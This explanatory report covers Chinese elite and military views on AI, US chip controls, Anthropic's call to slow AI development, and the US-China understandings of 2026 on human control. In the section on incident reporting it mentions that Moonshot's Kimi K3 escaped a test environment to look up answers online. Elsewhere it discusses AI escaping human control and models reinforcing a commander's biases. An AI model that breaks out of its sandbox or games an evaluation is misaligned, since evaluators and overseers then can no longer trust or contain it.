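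The experts were probably right that the United States led in 2022, and American operations against Iran suggest that it was still ahead in using AI in war in 2026. It is much harder to say how large the lead is now. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was pursuing AI for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. According to Lim, the three researchers concluded in *Foreign Affairs* that China's military AI programme was further along than most observers assume.

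Takagi raises a different possibility, that the PLA overestimates AI. He finds that PLA Daily writers know AI's dangers well but hope new forms of war will make today's problems irrelevant. One of them cited London's horse manure problem, which disappeared when cars replaced horses. Takagi compares these writers to the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who thought bombing alone could win wars. He says no country surrendered in the Second World War solely because of strategic bombing.

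### Can AI replace a commander?

PLA Daily usually argues that AI may sort information and draft options, but that a human commander must make the final decision because only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim found 45 articles that argued for final human authority over AI-enabled operations in 2018, and 153 in 2025. The total number of articles about AI also grew, from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this argument rose only from about 5% to 6%.

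Lim counted keywords and did not judge every article individually. Because the Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, his figures show the position the Commission has approved. Officers may privately think otherwise.

Other military publications leave more room for automation. Sizov reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* in August 2026 that algorithms should create the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Scholars writing in the same issue preferred that people and machines decide together. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) quotes the scholar Wang Ronghui, who argues that winning needs human initiative and creativity.

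The debate has become more urgent because Xi has removed so many commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Only one of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remains, and his career was in discipline inspection. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul think China's leaders may want AI to make up for officers they consider weak and inexperienced. Lim replies that there is almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily.

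Lim also warns that officers who have watched their superiors disappear may report what Xi wants to hear, and that AI planning systems would then rely on false reports. If a brigade reports that 95 of its 100 vehicles work when only 70 do, the AI will plan an attack with 25 vehicles that cannot move. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar would suffer much less because they do not depend on officers' reports.

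The leadership knows about false reporting, and new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against fabricated training results. Yet Lim found no article in PLA Daily that linked political pressure to bad data for AI. The newspaper's writers may not see the connection, or they may be unable to blame Xi's purges in a newspaper he controls.

AI could make the problem worse by reinforcing the views of commanders whose officers are afraid to disagree with them. In June 2026 a PLA Daily article warned that models trained on human feedback may confirm a commander's prejudices and leave out alternatives, according to the South China Morning Post.

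### Would AI make war more likely?

Most of the Chinese scholars whom Bresnick cites feared that AI and related technologies could destabilise relations between the great powers. An article in PLA Daily (May 2020) described an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be safer if both held back but neither dares to fall behind, so countries adopt AI before it is reliable. AI also shortens the time for decisions, which gives each side more reason to strike first.

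Two Beijing academics, Jia and Wang (2020), disagreed. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, they argued that AI improves existing ways of fighting without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They thought it strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and helps preserve the fragile balance between them.

Jia and Wang's argument depends heavily on whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces. Deterrence works if a country would have enough missiles left after a surprise attack to strike back. If AI could track submarines and mobile launchers by combining data from many sensors, a country might fear losing its missiles and feel pressure to use them early. The argument is much stronger if submarines stay hidden. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts are still debating how well remote sensing works underwater.

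China's own nuclear plans add another danger. The country is moving towards a "launch on warning" posture, in which it could fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's missiles arrive. According to Jamestown, this gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data, because leaders would have only minutes to decide. But even a very accurate system can produce false alarms. If it assessed 1,000 suspicious signals a year and wrongly classified one in 1,000 as an attack, leaders would face about one false alarm a year.

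### What the two governments have promised

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Xi and President Trump reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

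Bessent also described a narrower commitment, that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. A missile strike on a base would surely be a major action, but a drone choosing one truck to attack might not be. This wording could therefore allow many of the autonomous weapons that Chinese writers want.

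The understanding requires little of the PLA in principle, since PLA Daily has insisted on human authority for years, but in practice it conflicts with the desire for speed. PLA Daily writers discuss letting a commander supervise a weapon that acts within set limits and step in only when necessary. If the weapon acts within seconds, the commander may count as "involved" without having time to stop a mistake.

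Eight days after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Checking compliance would be difficult because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Trump and Xi had agreed in September to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Officials could use it to define a "major" action and specify how much time a human needs to make a real decision.

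## How do Chinese elites interpret US restrictions and calls to slow AI down?

Many Chinese scholars and state newspapers see American chip controls and warnings about AI as a single effort to keep China behind. Some Chinese scientists and officials also fear AI itself, but few of them conclude that China should slow down because an American company asks it to.

### Cai Cuihong's three stages

In August 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave Guancha.cn a history of US policy, dividing it into three stages, one for each of the last three presidential terms.

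| Period | What Washington mainly asked | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| First Trump term | Which Chinese companies may have American technology? | Entity List, investment screening, export licences |
| Biden | What limits how capable Chinese AI can become? | Controls on advanced chips, memory, chipmaking equipment and design software |
| Second Trump term | Whose AI will the rest of the world use? | Exports of American chips, models, software and standards to allies and partners |

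Biden's officials described their policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight control of a few critical technologies. Cai says they kept adding more technologies. She thinks Trump's second administration relies more on presidential discretion and deal-making, but does not see this as a relaxation.

Cai's stages overlap more than her dates suggest. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 already covered other countries' access to American chips. In November 2026, three months after Cai spoke, Trump's officials issued a typical second-stage measure, a rule on data centres abroad. More accurately, each administration kept its predecessor's tools and added new ones.

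The third stage helps explain why Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington had approved them. Cai says American chip companies want to keep selling to China partly because they would otherwise lose influence over technical standards. If she is right, a Chinese company that buys an H200 gets more computing power but also helps keep American technology dominant.

Cai expects Washington to discourage the use of Chinese models without formally banning them. It could put their developers on the Entity List, stop American companies from hosting the models, or make customers liable for security problems. She believes Washington's greatest fear is that such pressure will shift the competition from closed models, where China is trying to catch up with the United States, to open ones, where China is strong.

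She also describes disagreements among Americans. Republicans worry that early regulation will help China win, she says, while Democrats worry that unregulated AI will cause a public backlash. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China and Anthropic wants to sell fewer. But she thinks almost all of them see China as the main competitor and disagree only about how to compete and what to sacrifice for it. People who share this view are likely to interpret an American call to slow AI down as another proposal for beating China.

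When news of planned US-China talks on AI emerged in July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). The claim that Washington is afraid is hard to disprove if both restrictions and offers to talk count as evidence for it.

### Anthropic's May paper

On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing on a state visit, Anthropic published a policy paper called "2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership". In one scenario, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China and leads in setting the rules for AI. In the other, the two countries are roughly level, and China's strength in applying AI gives it the advantage. Anthropic preferred the first scenario and, to reach it, recommended tighter chip controls, less access to American models for Chinese laboratories, penalties for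 distillation and more promotion of American AI abroad.

In June, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, replied that the paper was "inexplicably ill-timed." It accused Anthropic of three commercial motives: to make its own technology look better by belittling China's, to use political power against competitors, and to win sales abroad with the US government's help. It also noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000.

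The reporters' best evidence was an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's for the same amount of text, and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. A company that charges so much more than its Chinese competitors would certainly benefit if governments kept those competitors out. The reporters advised Anthropic to cut its prices instead.

But a policy can be right even if a company profits from it, and the reporters explicitly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals. They objected to Anthropic's claim that Chinese AI depends heavily on American chips. Yet DeepSeek's founder largely agrees with Anthropic about the importance of chips. According to leaked minutes, he told investors that computing power explained all the differences between Chinese and American AI.

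### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started a bigger dispute on 12 September with an essay that argued AI companies should slow the development of frontier models to allow more time to manage the growing dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

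In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears Americans argue that the United States must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but that it can't do so unless China does too, and China won't. Amodei told CBS News that the possibility of China not slowing down was the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal.

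Chip controls could let American companies slow down without falling behind China. If they are six months ahead, they can pause for about six months before a Chinese company catches up. With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted in May, they could spend a year or two on safety. According to the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, one of Amodei's Chinese critics, Amodei also accepts that pacing AI would eventually require cooperation with China. On this view, the controls buy time but don't replace an agreement.

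The argument is coherent, but it depends on American companies using their lead to make AI safer. They could also use it to get further ahead, and Amodei's Chinese critics expect them to.

### The replies from Beijing

The most authoritative response, from Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun on 14 September, was also the mildest. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hinder good global governance of AI. In the remarks quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he did not mention Anthropic or say whether China would consider slowing down.

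Global Times was much harsher. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. That is plausible, because a laboratory cut off from other countries' safety work may have to learn from its own accidents, which could also harm the rest of the world.

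The experts Global Times interviewed for its news reports raised three main objections:

- **The proposal contradicts itself.** Xiang said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.
- **Anthropic has a commercial interest.** Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that it competes with Chinese open-source models.
- **Warnings make AI companies more important.** Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI in Shenzhen, said that a company whose technology supposedly decides the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure".

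Global Times chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general think. But Liu makes a good point. A government is more likely to protect and fund a company if it believes the company's product will decide the country's security.

Qi goes further and argues that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are not really in conflict, because both want to contain China. Some evidence supports this shared motive. Mike Johnson, speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, and Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead. But the two camps want opposite things from American AI companies, and it matters greatly to China whether its main competitors train their next models quickly or slowly.

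The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, one of Qi's experts, predicted that "no company will actually slow down." *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by early December both Amodei and Altman said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. Their statements are evidence against Ma's prediction, though outsiders have little way of measuring how much the companies slowed.

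### Gao Wen: "Development is paramount"

Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018 and now sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." He argued that regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry, and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy.

Gao did, however, support restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. This may overlap with Amodei's newest proposals, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because an AI that builds its own successor could well exceed its original design. But Gao would restrict particular systems, while Amodei wants the frontier as a whole to advance more slowly.

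Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the discussion, pointed to a problem for Gao's approach. He said that even the most advanced developers might be unable to predict when a model will go beyond its limits. If so, regulators who wait until they can identify a dangerous system may act too late.

Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from each crash, so the comparison works well for AI failures that people can survive and study, but much less well for an AI that permanently escapes human control.

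Other speakers sounded more cautious than Gao. Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said the main issue in AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, according to Xinhua.

### A DeepSeek engineer on who should control AI

Engineers at Chinese AI companies rarely discuss these questions as openly as Liu Shengyu did in a personal blog post on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Liu works at DeepSeek on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the post, written after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model, went viral.

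Liu imagined two futures. In one, which Liu called communism, AI makes society far more productive and people live much better. Liu stopped there, worried that censors would block the post. In the other, which resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources, and a tiny minority uses the best AI while everyone else gets a weak version.

Liu expected AI to match Liu's skill at writing kernels within six months to a year. Liu wrote that slowing the work down would not help, because other companies' models would end Liu's career anyway. With everyone so determined to destroy themselves, Liu saw "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

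Liu concluded that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and especially did not want Anthropic to control the best AI. This opinion suits Liu's company, which gives its models away, but Liu was frank about the personal toll of the work.

The post helps explain why Americans and Chinese can interpret the same company so differently. The subtitle of Zhang's article mentions "the boy who cried wolf". An American who trusts Anthropic can point out that it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and slowed its own research, both of which cost it money, as evidence that it acts on its convictions. A Chinese reader may notice that Anthropic shared Mythos with American companies such as Apple and Google, accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation and asks Washington for tougher chip controls, so its convictions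 always seem to favour the United States.

Both could be right about the facts, because Amodei can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also that Americans should have the best AI first. Better proof of his sincerity would not reassure someone like Liu, who objects to a few companies having so much power, whatever their motives.

### Which dangers worry people in China?

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about AI on the same day as Liu's post. He worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. His next concern was cyberattacks that would make it easier to steal personal data. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), he did not mention human extinction.

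Thorbecke gives an example that combines both of Chen's fears. Earlier that month Calif, a small Californian security company, showed how it could simulate a major breach of WeChat, which hundreds of millions of Chinese people use for messages, payments and much else. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since reduced the danger. Chen's priorities also suit his job, since his ministry hunts foreign spies and protects the Party's rule.

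Some Chinese scientists worry more about AI itself. In 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a statement, also signed by Altman and Amodei, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction because people had found no way to protect themselves from systems that exploit human weaknesses. He thought this was possible even with the AI of the time, which did not truly understand anything. He also warned that, in the longer term, nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humans.

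In November 2026 the Party's own journal, *Qiushi*, also carried an article warning about an intelligence explosion. The article does not commit the government to a policy, but its publication there shows that Chinese officials can treat the danger as a legitimate subject and not just as an American scare story.

In April 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, Nick Corvino and a colleague surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, some of China's future elite. About 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and about 85% wanted the government to regulate it. The students considered AI less likely to cause human extinction than nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or natural disasters. Yet about 60% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

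The students answered when AI was much weaker, so their views may have changed a lot. They had not heard of Amodei's proposal. But their answers show that people can at the same time be optimistic about AI, want strict rules for it and think the two countries need each other's help.

### How can someone fear AI and still oppose a pause?

A pause favors the leader. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and everyone stops training new models for a year. When training resumes, the Americans are still six months ahead, and Chinese companies have lost a year in which they might have caught up.

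China could fall further behind during a pause, because chip factories would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 have about 25 times the computing power of Huawei's. Nvidia sells to many countries, but if tighter controls kept its chips out of China, American companies would probably have a much bigger advantage in compute after the pause than before it. A pause of several years might instead help China by giving it time to develop its own lithography machines.

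Distrust is another obstacle. A Chinese official who believes that AI might escape human control may still doubt that American companies would stop, or that anyone could check. If the companies kept training in secret, China would face both a dangerous technology and a rival with a larger lead. The argument Thompson describes shows that Americans have the same worry about China, so someone in either country can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

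None of this gives China a reason to oppose a slowdown by the United States alone, which would make it easier for China to catch up. The Chinese critics mostly object to the chip controls that Amodei attached to a slowdown, and to rules that China had no part in writing. Their replies therefore do not show how Beijing would respond to a joint slowdown without new chip controls. Gao's statement suggests that Beijing would still be hard to persuade.

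Racing also carries a risk that the replies in Global Times mostly leave out. If AI could escape human control, an escaped Chinese system would be no safer for China than an American one. Liu is more honest about this in the post, which describes the race as self-destructive even though Liu chooses to join it.

### What would Chinese scholars cooperate on?

In May 2026 Cai's research centre at Fudan called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026)). By August Cai herself was warning against high expectations. She told Guancha.cn that cooperation works best on dangers that cross borders, that no country can handle alone, and that the two sides can address without revealing their most sensitive technology. She proposed four areas:

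- **Strategic security.** The two countries should keep AI from causing military miscalculation, above all by keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. She considers this the most urgent area.
- **Risk governance.** They could develop common ways to test whether models help people make biological weapons, contain malicious code or pursue goals their users never gave them. They could also promise not to use AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities.
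- **Public goods.** They could work together on public health, climate and disaster warnings.
- **Global governance.** They could help developing countries take part in making rules and get more computing power and data.

Cai excludes advanced chips, training data and the core abilities of models. Even shared testing could be difficult, because a detailed test for hacking ability reveals what its designers know about hacking, and a developer that has seen the test can train its model to pass.

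Reporting accidents may be easier. In Hong Kong, Gong urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. A hotline is of little use without such an agreement. For example, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up answers online, one government might have seen a warning sign of losing control and the other an ordinary software bug.

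### What did Xi and Trump agree in November 2026?

Xi and Trump had already taken some steps towards such a system. In May they agreed to begin official talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After their Washington summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

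The two governments met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and described the result differently. Lawder and Chiacu report that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the American version on television the next day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of AI | Both leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in decisions | No mention |
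| Control of AI in general | Agreement also includes other safeguards, which Bessent did not specify | Xi said the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| What the two sides agreed | A limit on autonomous military action | An action plan for stable relations, with no details on AI |

The Chinese account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's. It describes human control of AI as something Xi called for, not something the two leaders agreed on. Xi's wording is also broader, covering civilian AI as well as weapons. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing wanted to avoid a public commitment that would limit its armed forces or Bessent made a general conversation sound more definite than it was.

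Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, but he also said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He welcomed the limits on data centres abroad that Washington had issued that week. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese commentators who already believed that Americans use safety to protect their lead could find support in Bessent's remarks.

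The September dialogue was supposed to meet by November. But Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to the South China Morning Post, which Kanchwala cites. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
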